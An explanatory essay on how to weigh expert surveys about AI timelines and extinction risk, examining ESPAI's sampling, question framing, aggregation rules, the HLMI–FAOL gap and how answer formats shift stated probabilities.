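# How much weight to give expert surveys about the future of AI

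## What the surveys ask and how answers become headline numbers

In expert surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), people who work on AI or study its effects estimate when machines will reach some level of ability or how probable some consequence is. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009. Two of the best-known results come from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran that October. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported even odds that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reported a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in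 order, so at least half of the respondents to that question answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less.

The 2047 figure is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. It also told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. So 2047 is a conditional forecast of technical feasibility. Someone who expects a war or a collapse in research funding could give an early date for HLMI and still doubt that it will arrive by then.

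Other respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which the survey defines as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". As with HLMI, this means that it is feasible for machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put HLMI and FAOL almost seventy years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and one might expect the two to arrive at about the same time.

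The 5% figure comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Here, "extinction-level outcome" means any outcome that fits that description, including a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

### The main surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

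Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four rounds of ESPAI, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Because the questions have stayed almost identical, the rounds are easier to compare with one another than with other surveys. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider invitations probably don't explain the thirteen-year shift.

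The 2024 round, like earlier ones, asked researchers who had published at top AI venues when AI will reach human-level ability, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be. AI Impacts published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, a title which suggests that expected dates had moved earlier again. This round added a link for people who declined the invitation to say why, and twelve of the tens of thousands contacted used it. The 2047 and 5% figures come from the 2023 round, which is no longer the latest, so anyone who quotes them should give the year.

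The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed people in other ways. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters were far more sceptical than the AI researchers. According to the forum post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor or would have transformed the world as profoundly. In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions every month to computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

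### From one reply to a headline

Suppose a researcher published a paper in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Before her opinion becomes part of a number in a newspaper, AI Impacts chooses whom to invite, words the question, records her reply and combines it with the others.

AI Impacts built its invitation list by collecting the names of authors from six leading conferences and journals. It found working or once-working email addresses for 92% of them, 20,066 people in all. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. This one leaves out engineers at AI companies who never publish and economists who study automation in economics journals, so it can miss people whose views a reader would want to know. A separate error, non-response bias, arises if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who ignore the email.

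Pollsters who survey the general public can correct some of this by weighting. If too few young people reply, pollsters give each young person's answer more weight so that the sample matches census figures. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found through the programmes of 21 AI-related conferences. It did not weight their answers because there is no census or other definitive benchmark for AI experts.

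*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The audience of an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event about existential risk are presumably more worried about it than most. But some of the gap may have arisen because the organisers also added a qualification to the question, offered bands instead of a blank for a number, and asked more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI.

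Each respondent is randomly assigned questions about either HLMI or FAOL, in one of two formats. Respondents either estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached by certain years (the fixed-years framing) or give the years by which it reaches certain probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing). A person with a settled opinion should give equivalent answers in either format, but AI Impacts found that answers differed between the two. This is a framing effect, a shift in answers caused by a change of wording or format that ought not to matter. AI Impacts pools the answers from both formats to get the 2047 figure, so a survey that used only one of them would have produced a different year.

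Survey questions can also be too vague. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave to an extinction-level outcome was for literal extinction. Some wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, so two people can both answer 5% and mean different events.

Suppose our researcher is randomly assigned the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities framing. She has to say in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and she writes 5, 20 and 50. Those three answers give a rough sketch of a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible arrival date is. Drawing out and recording a judgment in this way is called elicitation, and an elicitation error is a mismatch between what she thinks and what she writes. This might happen because she has never considered the question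 before or because she likes round numbers. On the extinction question, a critic might suspect that people who write 5% mean only "very small", perhaps a thousandth of a percent. Grace replies that someone who had so small a chance in mind and felt they should enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. That is a fair answer to the worry about rounding, but it doesn't show that people have a firm sense of such small probabilities.

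To combine the replies to the timing questions, AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100% as the years pass. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points exactly. A curve that fits our researcher's answers at 10% and 50% reaches 90% after about 53 years, whereas she had written 50. The curve also gives probabilities for years she didn't mention, such as about 58% for 2047, 24 years after the survey. AI Impacts then averages all the respondents' curves year by year. The resulting curve, built from 1,714 replies, reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

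The year 2047 comes from the average curve, so it could result without any respondent writing it, and it doesn't show that researchers agreed on that date. Individual curves varied widely. The published margin of error around the average curve shrank between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this happened because more people responded, which makes the estimate of the average more precise, and not because their views had moved closer together.

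An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many answers into one figure, and different rules can give very different figures. For the extinction question, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, while the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, was 16.2%. Five invented answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% give the same results: the middle answer is 5%, and the sum of 81 divided by five is 16.2. The 65% answer pulls up the mean, but the median would still be 5% if that answer were 10%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a writer who wants to alarm or reassure readers can choose between them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of individual forecasts alongside the combined forecast, which would at least make the disagreement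 visible.

Journalists then shorten what is left. The headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely spread answers as a joint claim by researchers, and left out disempowerment. The article also gave 5% as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, but the version of the question that mentioned an inability to control AI had a median of 10%. The 5% came from versions that did not mention control. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, nearly all the headlines in early January 2024 were variations on the 5% claim.

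### Evidence about researchers and evidence about the future

The median respondent in October 2023 put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%. This figure can indicate what researchers believe if the respondents resemble the wider group and the question captures their opinion. People also use it as an estimate of the danger itself, which makes sense only if the respondents' opinions are a reliable guide to what will happen.

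Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular talent for forecasting, or for judging the non-technical forces that will shape AI. The 2047 estimate could therefore be wrong by decades, but the survey would still be a sound record of researchers' opinions. That record has some value of its own. Grace argues that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey answers refute that assumption even if they are poor forecasts.

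A group can be unrepresentative of AI researchers and still forecast well. Superforecasters are mostly not AI researchers, so their 13% estimate is not evidence of what AI researchers think, but it might still be the better forecast. That depends on how well skill at questions about the next year or two carries over to questions about 2070, and nobody has scored superforecasters over such a long period. Similarly, if mainly the best-informed researchers replied to a survey, the results would misrepresent the profession's views but might be more accurate forecasts.

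Framing effects make surveys less reliable both as evidence of what researchers believe and as forecasts. If similar respondents give a much later date when the question's format changes, then "researchers expect HLMI by 2047" overstates how firm their opinion is, and the two dates cannot both be right as forecasts. Less precise conclusions may still hold. The three versions of the extinction question in 2023 had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%, which supports the claim that the typical respondent did not treat the risk as negligible, but not the claim that they put it at 5% rather than 10%.

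The thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is interesting as a record of belief, and the arrival of ChatGPT between the two rounds is a plausible reason for it. But planners who had relied on 2060 have reason to treat the next date as tentative. Even if new evidence justified the revision, a forecast that moved so far in about a year was not a firm basis for decisions.

Grace offers a modest defence of using the numbers as forecasts. Any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on guesses about benefits and harms, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. This argument seems right, but unstated guesses are a low standard of comparison, and Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable.

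Stronger support would have to come from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them occur. A single event can't test this, because a sensible 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is compatible with its arrival in either 2040 or 2060. For extinction, the test is impossible even in principle, since nobody would be left to record the result. Any evidence that researchers' long-range probabilities deserve trust therefore has to come from other questions that resolve soon enough to check.

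## Experiments on how timeline questions are worded

As an experiment within their survey, Grace and colleagues worded their questions about HLMI differently for two groups of researchers. One group's answers give even odds of HLMI by 2040, and the other's by 2057. The 2047 date combines the answers of both groups.

In a split-sample experiment, the organisers divide respondents at random and give each group a different version of a question. Apart from chance differences, the groups are then alike in specialism, optimism and anything else that might affect a forecast. If the groups are large and their answers differ by a lot, the wording must be the cause. Comparing two separate surveys can't show this, because the surveys also differ in who was asked and when.

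Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable if people skip a version of a question they find annoying, but few people skipped questions in ESPAI. AI Impacts found that on average 96% of the people who saw one of the main questions in 2023 answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for a question about how many years until machines can do the job of an AI researcher.

Each respondent saw one question format throughout the questionnaire, to reduce confusion, so the inconsistency appears only in comparisons between the groups. It is still evidence about individuals, because each researcher was assigned to a group at random and would probably have given a different date in the other one. Asking everyone in both formats would reveal contradictions directly, but people might adjust their second answer to agree with their first, which would hide the effect.

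### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

In both formats, respondents give three points on the same curve of their probability of HLMI over time. The fixed-years framing uses 10, 20 and 40 years after the survey for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. One could similarly ask a hiker how high she will be after two hours, or when she will reach 1,000 metres. If she has a definite route and pace in mind, her answers should be consistent.

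In 2023, answers from the researchers in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while answers from those in the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the 2023 gap is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

The 17 and the 34 come from fitted curves, and one might suspect that the fitting created the gap. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, published the median answers before any fitting:

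| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities framing: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years framing: chance within the years offered |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

For HLMI, the two formats produced inconsistent answers at 20 years. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group said that the chance would reach 50% within 20 years. If AI Impacts had asked that group for their probability at 20 years, consistent answers would have had a median of at least 50%. The fixed-years group's median was 30%. The waiting times also differ by a factor of two at both points that can be compared: 5 years versus 10 for a 10% chance, and 20 years versus 40 for a 50% chance.

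For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance 70 years away, while the fixed-years group gave only a 10% chance at 50 years. One person could hold both views if she expected the probability to climb steeply between 50 and 70 years from now, even though the contrast looks starker than the one for HLMI. The answers can be compared fairly at 10%, which the fixed-probabilities group placed 40 years away and the fixed-years group 50. That gap is in the same direction as the one for HLMI but much smaller in proportion.

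The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of this by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at that year or sooner, so the first group's median answer would have been near the sceptical end of the second group.

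Adamczewski remarks that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree, and that may be the better description. A researcher who had already settled on a date for HLMI would give the same date in answer to either question. It seems more likely that many respondents work out an answer on the spot, and that the form of the question affects how they do it. Saying that researchers expect the chance of HLMI to reach 50% somewhere between about 2040 and 2057 would therefore be closer to the evidence than citing 2047 alone. That range reflects only the effect of the question format, and individual answers vary much more widely.

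### Why the format might matter

Fixed-probabilities questions are awkward for sceptics. Someone who thinks that machines will never do every job can write 0% for each year in the fixed-years format, but in the fixed-probabilities format she has to name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Some people wrote enormous numbers, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. If other sceptics left the question blank, the group's dates would come out too early. But skipping rates were low, which limits this effect. Removing even the most sceptical tenth of a group would move its median only to the former 45th percentile, which is very unlikely to cut it from 40 years to 20.

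Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts a person's next estimate even when the number is irrelevant to the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys. In the fixed-years framing, the obvious anchors are the years given in the question. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that the organisers consider this the plausible range and spread her probabilities across it.

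The data count against a strong version of this idea. At 20 years, which both groups saw, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If respondents simply spread their probabilities over the years offered, these answers would be similar, because the two questions offered nearly the same years. The choice of years could still have a smaller effect. To measure it, the organisers could offer one random group 5, 10 and 20 years and another 20, 40 and 80, then compare the answers for year 20. The 2023 survey can't be used to measure this effect because it offered the same three years to everyone who got the HLMI question in this format.

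Anchoring could also depend on whether a question asks for a number of years or a probability. If respondents start from a low number and don't adjust far enough upward, they would give too few years, which makes HLMI early, or too low a probability, which makes it late. That matches the direction of the gap that ESPAI finds every time. The explanation could be tested by changing the fixed-years question to ask for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived, in which case the same tendency should make the dates earlier. Until someone runs that version, the explanation is a guess that fits the existing results.

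AI Impacts also discusses a much larger effect, on answers about extinction rather than timelines. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they read examples of rare events first, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace knows of no other observation of the effect and is wary of relying on it. The experiment introduced the examples and the answer format together, so anchoring on small numbers is only one possible explanation.

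Researchers who study how to elicit probability distributions from people have long worried about the pull of starting values and the difficulty of thinking about the far ends of a range. Those concerns make the ESPAI result unsurprising, but they don't establish its cause. The data can rule out a difference in how people understood the milestone. Both formats used the same definition of HLMI and the same instructions, so a respondent who took "every task" to mean "every office task" was equally likely to end up in either group.

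### Tasks against occupations

Forecasts differ far more depending on whether AI Impacts asks about tasks or occupations. The table shows when the combined forecast reached 50% in each round, with years from the survey in brackets.

| Round | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (37 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 104 years |
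| 2023 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 69 years |

The first pair comes from the survey in Grace's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which summarised the estimates as 45 years for all tasks and 120 for all human jobs. The gap between the two estimates has exceeded sixty years in every round in the table.

Respondents put FAOL most of a human lifetime after HLMI, and it is hard to see how the two could be so far apart. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations, operates, deals with complications and explains the result to the family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these. They can also fit the tasks together and decide what comes first, because that is itself a task and the HLMI definition covers it. Once HLMI exists, every occupation should therefore be automatable, apart from some quibbles about definitions.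 FAOL might even come first, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

The format of the question is not to blame, because the raw medians show the gap in both formats.

Random assignment therefore shows that something in the FAOL part of the questionnaire makes people give later dates. The two parts differ in several ways, so it doesn't show what causes this. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences besides the definitions.

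One difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research, any of which could push the date back. This must explain some of the gap if respondents took the instruction seriously, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't explain most of it. Adamczewski's figures for AI Impacts put the average FAOL curve at 20% in 2051, a few years after the HLMI curve has passed 50%. If the instruction were the only real difference between the questions, respondents would have to think that the chance of a major disruption by 2051 is at least 60%, because a 40% chance of undisrupted science multiplied by a 50% chance of success if science is undisrupted already makes 20%. The 60% is only rough, since the calculation treats an average curve as if one person held it, but it would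 be surprising if AI researchers were that pessimistic about the next three decades.

The other difference is that the FAOL group answered questions about individual occupations first. They gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). AI Impacts then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to give a date for that too, before asking about all occupations. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first and could answer with a general impression of how fast AI is improving.

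A respondent who has just thought of a job that machines might not do for a century would probably not say that machines will do all jobs in twenty years. The four named occupations probably don't explain the late dates. In the 2016 survey, Grace reported forecasts of 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail work and 2053 for surgeons, all earlier than the 2061 date for HLMI. If the warm-up is responsible, the last and hardest occupation is the more likely cause, either because its date serves as an anchor or because it reminds people how much "all" includes.

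If the second explanation is right, the FAOL answers would be the more considered ones. The blogger thezvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that the HLMI definition is demanding because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. A respondent who pictures a brilliant program on a server, and forgets about fitting a boiler in an old house, will give too early a date for what the question literally describes. Thinking about a particular difficult job would correct that mistake. But focusing on one hard example can also make people overlook everything else that would have changed by then, including how much research machines would be doing. We can't tell from the survey which group thought about the matter better, and checking the accuracy of either kind of answer requires forecasts that have already come due.

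People may also read the terms differently. "Full automation of labor" may suggest a world in which nobody works, although AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Someone who missed that instruction would add decades for regulation, unions and customers who prefer a human. Separating this explanation from the other two would take more groups: one that answers the FAOL question with no warm-up, one that names the hardest task before answering about HLMI, and one that gets the disruption instruction with FAOL.

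A third approach provides some evidence without asking for a date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way in that time, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the HLMI date less than it seems to, because each projection covers one area of AI, and HLMI requires all of them since it includes "every task". The method also assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 17% said the first half.

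Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A year before the survey, in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the organisers had described their own headline HLMI figure as biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

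### Whether changes between rounds can be trusted

The best argument for repeating the same flawed questions in every round is that a constant bias doesn't affect the measured change between rounds. If a question's wording adds ten years to everybody's answer in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one round from the other removes those ten years.

The argument works only if the error stays constant, either as a number of years or as a ratio. The format effect for HLMI looks more like a constant ratio, since one format doubled the wait. Suppose that researchers' real expectation falls from 20 years to 15. A wording that doubles every answer will show a fall from 40 to 30, which is the correct percentage drop (25%) but twice the real drop in years.

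The shift between 2022 and 2023 fits this pattern closely. The expected wait fell by about 35% on both questions, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL, although the HLMI date moved only 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48. "Researchers cut their expected wait by about a third" is therefore a more robust finding than "researchers moved the date by thirteen years".

Other checks also suggest that the shift was real. Grace and colleagues compared answers to the fixed-probabilities framing from both years, using a test that sets aside the most extreme answers, and found that the changes in HLMI (p = .0001) and FAOL (p = .0052) were very unlikely to be due to chance. Even the 2023 format that produced the later forecast, at 34 years, gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast of the year before. Forecasts for narrower tasks also moved earlier, but only by one year on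 average. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later.

The same method gives no clear answer for the period from 2016 to 2022. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, while the wait for FAOL rose from 120 to 142. If both questions measured one underlying belief with a constant error, their answers would move in opposite directions only by chance. Chance is quite possible here, because the 2016 round was the smallest of the four. But a writer who had only the HLMI figures would conclude that researchers had become a little more optimistic about the speed of progress, and one who had only the FAOL figures would conclude the opposite. The answers to narrower questions don't support the HLMI result either, since 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys.

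A framing error can also change between survey rounds when the question is repeated word for word. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of its questionnaire in 2023, which could matter if earlier questions affect later answers, as the FAOL results suggest they may. Words can also change their meaning between rounds. In 2022 a researcher who read "unaided machines" may have pictured a robot arm or a program that plays Go, and a year later she probably pictured ChatGPT. Her date could then move because she was picturing a different machine, even if she hadn't changed her mind about the hardest tasks.

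A single date can't show whether the apparent further move in the 2024 round reflects a change of belief. That depends on whether the answers moved in both question formats, whether HLMI and FAOL moved together, and whether they moved by a similar proportion.

People have tended to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open question whether the recent move to earlier dates is a response to progress or a continuation of that habit. The ESPAI results up to 2023 favour a response to progress, at least for HLMI, because the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 37 and then to 24, whereas a habit of saying "about twenty years" would have kept it constant. But 24 years is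 within the habitual range, and the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was exactly 20. If the expected wait stays at about twenty years in later rounds, habit will become the better explanation.

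## Experiments on how risk questions are worded

AI Impacts also ran a split-sample experiment on its extinction question. In 2023 it gave each respondent one of three versions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The only differences were in the cause and in whether there was a deadline. Grace and colleagues reported these answers:

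| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The paper once describes the last column as the share who answered more than 10%. That must be a mistake, because if 51% of a group had answered more than 10%, the group's median could not be 10%.

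Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Terrorists might, for example, use an obedient AI to design a virus. Any catastrophe caused by loss of control would also be caused by AI advances, so the general wording should get at least as high a probability, but its median was lower. AI Impacts also got medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, when it asked 149 people the general question and 162 people the one about loss of control.

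The medians exaggerate the difference, though. Among people who got the general wording, at least half answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone chose a number in between. When answers bunch like this, a group's median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half its members answer 10% or more. Mentioning control raised that share by only four percentage points. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten.

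The deadline had a clearer effect, though it does not show in the medians. Both versions about "future AI advances" had a median of 5%, but the share answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41% when AI Impacts added the hundred-year limit. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The drop makes sense, because a catastrophe is less likely within a century than at any time.

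In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace combines the versions by reasoning that a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. If the typical respondent gives 5% for the next hundred years, she argues, the typical researcher must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. The same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version would put the risk from all AI causes at 10% or more, yet the median was 5% when AI Impacts asked about all causes directly. So "at least 5%" is a fair summary of the answers, but researchers' answers to one version can't be inferred from their answers to another.

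### Why describing a cause may raise the answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994, partly to explain why people sometimes judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. In an earlier experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than to a flood that deadly anywhere in North America.

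According to support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description has more support if it brings more evidence or more convincing stories to mind. The judged probability of A, as against its alternative B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Suppose that "future AI advances" causing a catastrophe has a support of 1 in a researcher's mind, and that everything turning out otherwise has a support of 19. Her answer will be 1/20, or 5%. If the words "human inability to control" remind her of a story she finds plausible, the support might double to 2. Her answer would then be 2/21, or about 9.5%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

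The formula also implies that spelling out the alternatives should lower the answer, and responses to another ESPAI question fit this. AI Impacts told all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but only 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more, and its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. The mean was lower even though respondents were told to assume HLMI, which might have been expected to raise their answers. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because having to make five numbers add up to 100% may discourage large answers for other reasons.

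The 10% median could also arise if respondents took the loss of control for granted and estimated only how likely it would be to end in catastrophe. That conditional probability can consistently be higher than the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause. To decide between the explanations, AI Impacts could ask one group for the chance both that people lose control and that this causes a catastrophe, and ask another group about a different specific cause, such as engineered viruses. If naming a specific cause still raises the answers, support theory is probably right.

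If describing a cause makes people rate it as more likely, then asking about several causes separately and adding up the answers is a poor way to estimate the total risk from AI, because the sum would be too high.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The differences between the ESPAI versions are far smaller than the one Karger and colleagues found in 2023. For a Forecasting Research Institute study of existential risk, they surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the public's answers with those of the experts and superforecasters in the XPT. Answering in percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

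In a follow-up survey, the researchers first showed participants from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. These included a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Participants then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

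The first estimate of total extinction risk, 5% (1 in 20), was 750,000 times the second. For AI, the ratio was 600,000. The new answer for total risk was also close to one of the examples: the median participant rated extinction a little less likely than a given baby becoming president. This is roughly the answer one would expect from people who think of extinction as "very unlikely" and use the examples to decide what number that means.

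The figure of 1 in 15 million may not reflect what the graduates really believed, because the "1 in X" format also causes confusion. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against using it to compare risks, because readers may assume that a bigger denominator means a bigger risk and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. The same review finds that frequencies can be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and suggests giving important figures in more than one format.

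Critics have used the experiment against ESPAI, which asks for percentages. If the public's 5% can become 1 in 15 million when the format changes, perhaps the researchers' 5% can too. One of Grace's several replies is that rounding can't explain the researchers' 5%. That doesn't settle the matter, because rounding can't explain the graduates' answers either, and their median was 5% in one format and minuscule in the other. Many of them probably had no number in mind until the format suggested a range.

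Grace also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Would 10% mean less than 2%, and what would 50% mean? Many respondents gave these higher numbers, and it would be odd if they were all trying to write something tiny. This is a good argument against an error that affects only small numbers. It is weaker if the format shifts the whole scale, because a worried person might then write 50% in one format and 1 in 1,000 in the other, and still give a higher answer than everyone else in both.

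Her best reply is that respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If a few examples of rare events were enough to lower estimates permanently, people who think about AI risk for years should have come across such examples and lowered theirs. Worried people are more likely to spend time on the subject in the first place, so the comparison can't isolate how thinking about it affects an estimate. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the 5% would fall sharply after a little reflection.

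Grace adds that even if the effect is real and common, we wouldn't know which format gives more reliable answers. She is right, so the experiment doesn't support replacing 5% with a much smaller figure. But we also don't know how much of the 5% is due to the percentage format.

Question wording may sway experts less than the public. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training and knowledge of the subject could protect them from its effects. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), said that the team had been surprised by the size of the effect and expected a smaller one among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect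 spanned six orders of magnitude, so even one a thousand times weaker would turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 15,000, which many governments would treat quite differently.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives AI researchers both formats. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director and the experiment's lead author, said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He added that the tournament's risk estimates might be too high or too low.

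A replication would also have to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which matters more. One thought that a list full of rare events would affect answers more. Another thought the format would, because people mostly see "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with things like elections, where either result is quite possible. One design they discussed would show some people the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and show others more common events in the "1 in X" format, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die or a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Two more groups would see the original combinations, so that the researchers could measure each effect separately.

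### What "extinction" leaves out

AI Impacts included disempowerment in its question because it was interested in any future that is effectively the end of humanity. This makes the question broader but vaguer. In the same survey, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. If such a regime took over the world permanently, nearly everyone would lose power to a few other people. It is hard to say whether that would disempower "the human species", so two respondents who expect the same future could answer differently.

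A researcher who answers 5% could mean a 4.9% chance of disempowerment and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Her answer is only an upper limit on her probability of extinction, and anyone who reports that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction is treating that limit as an estimate.

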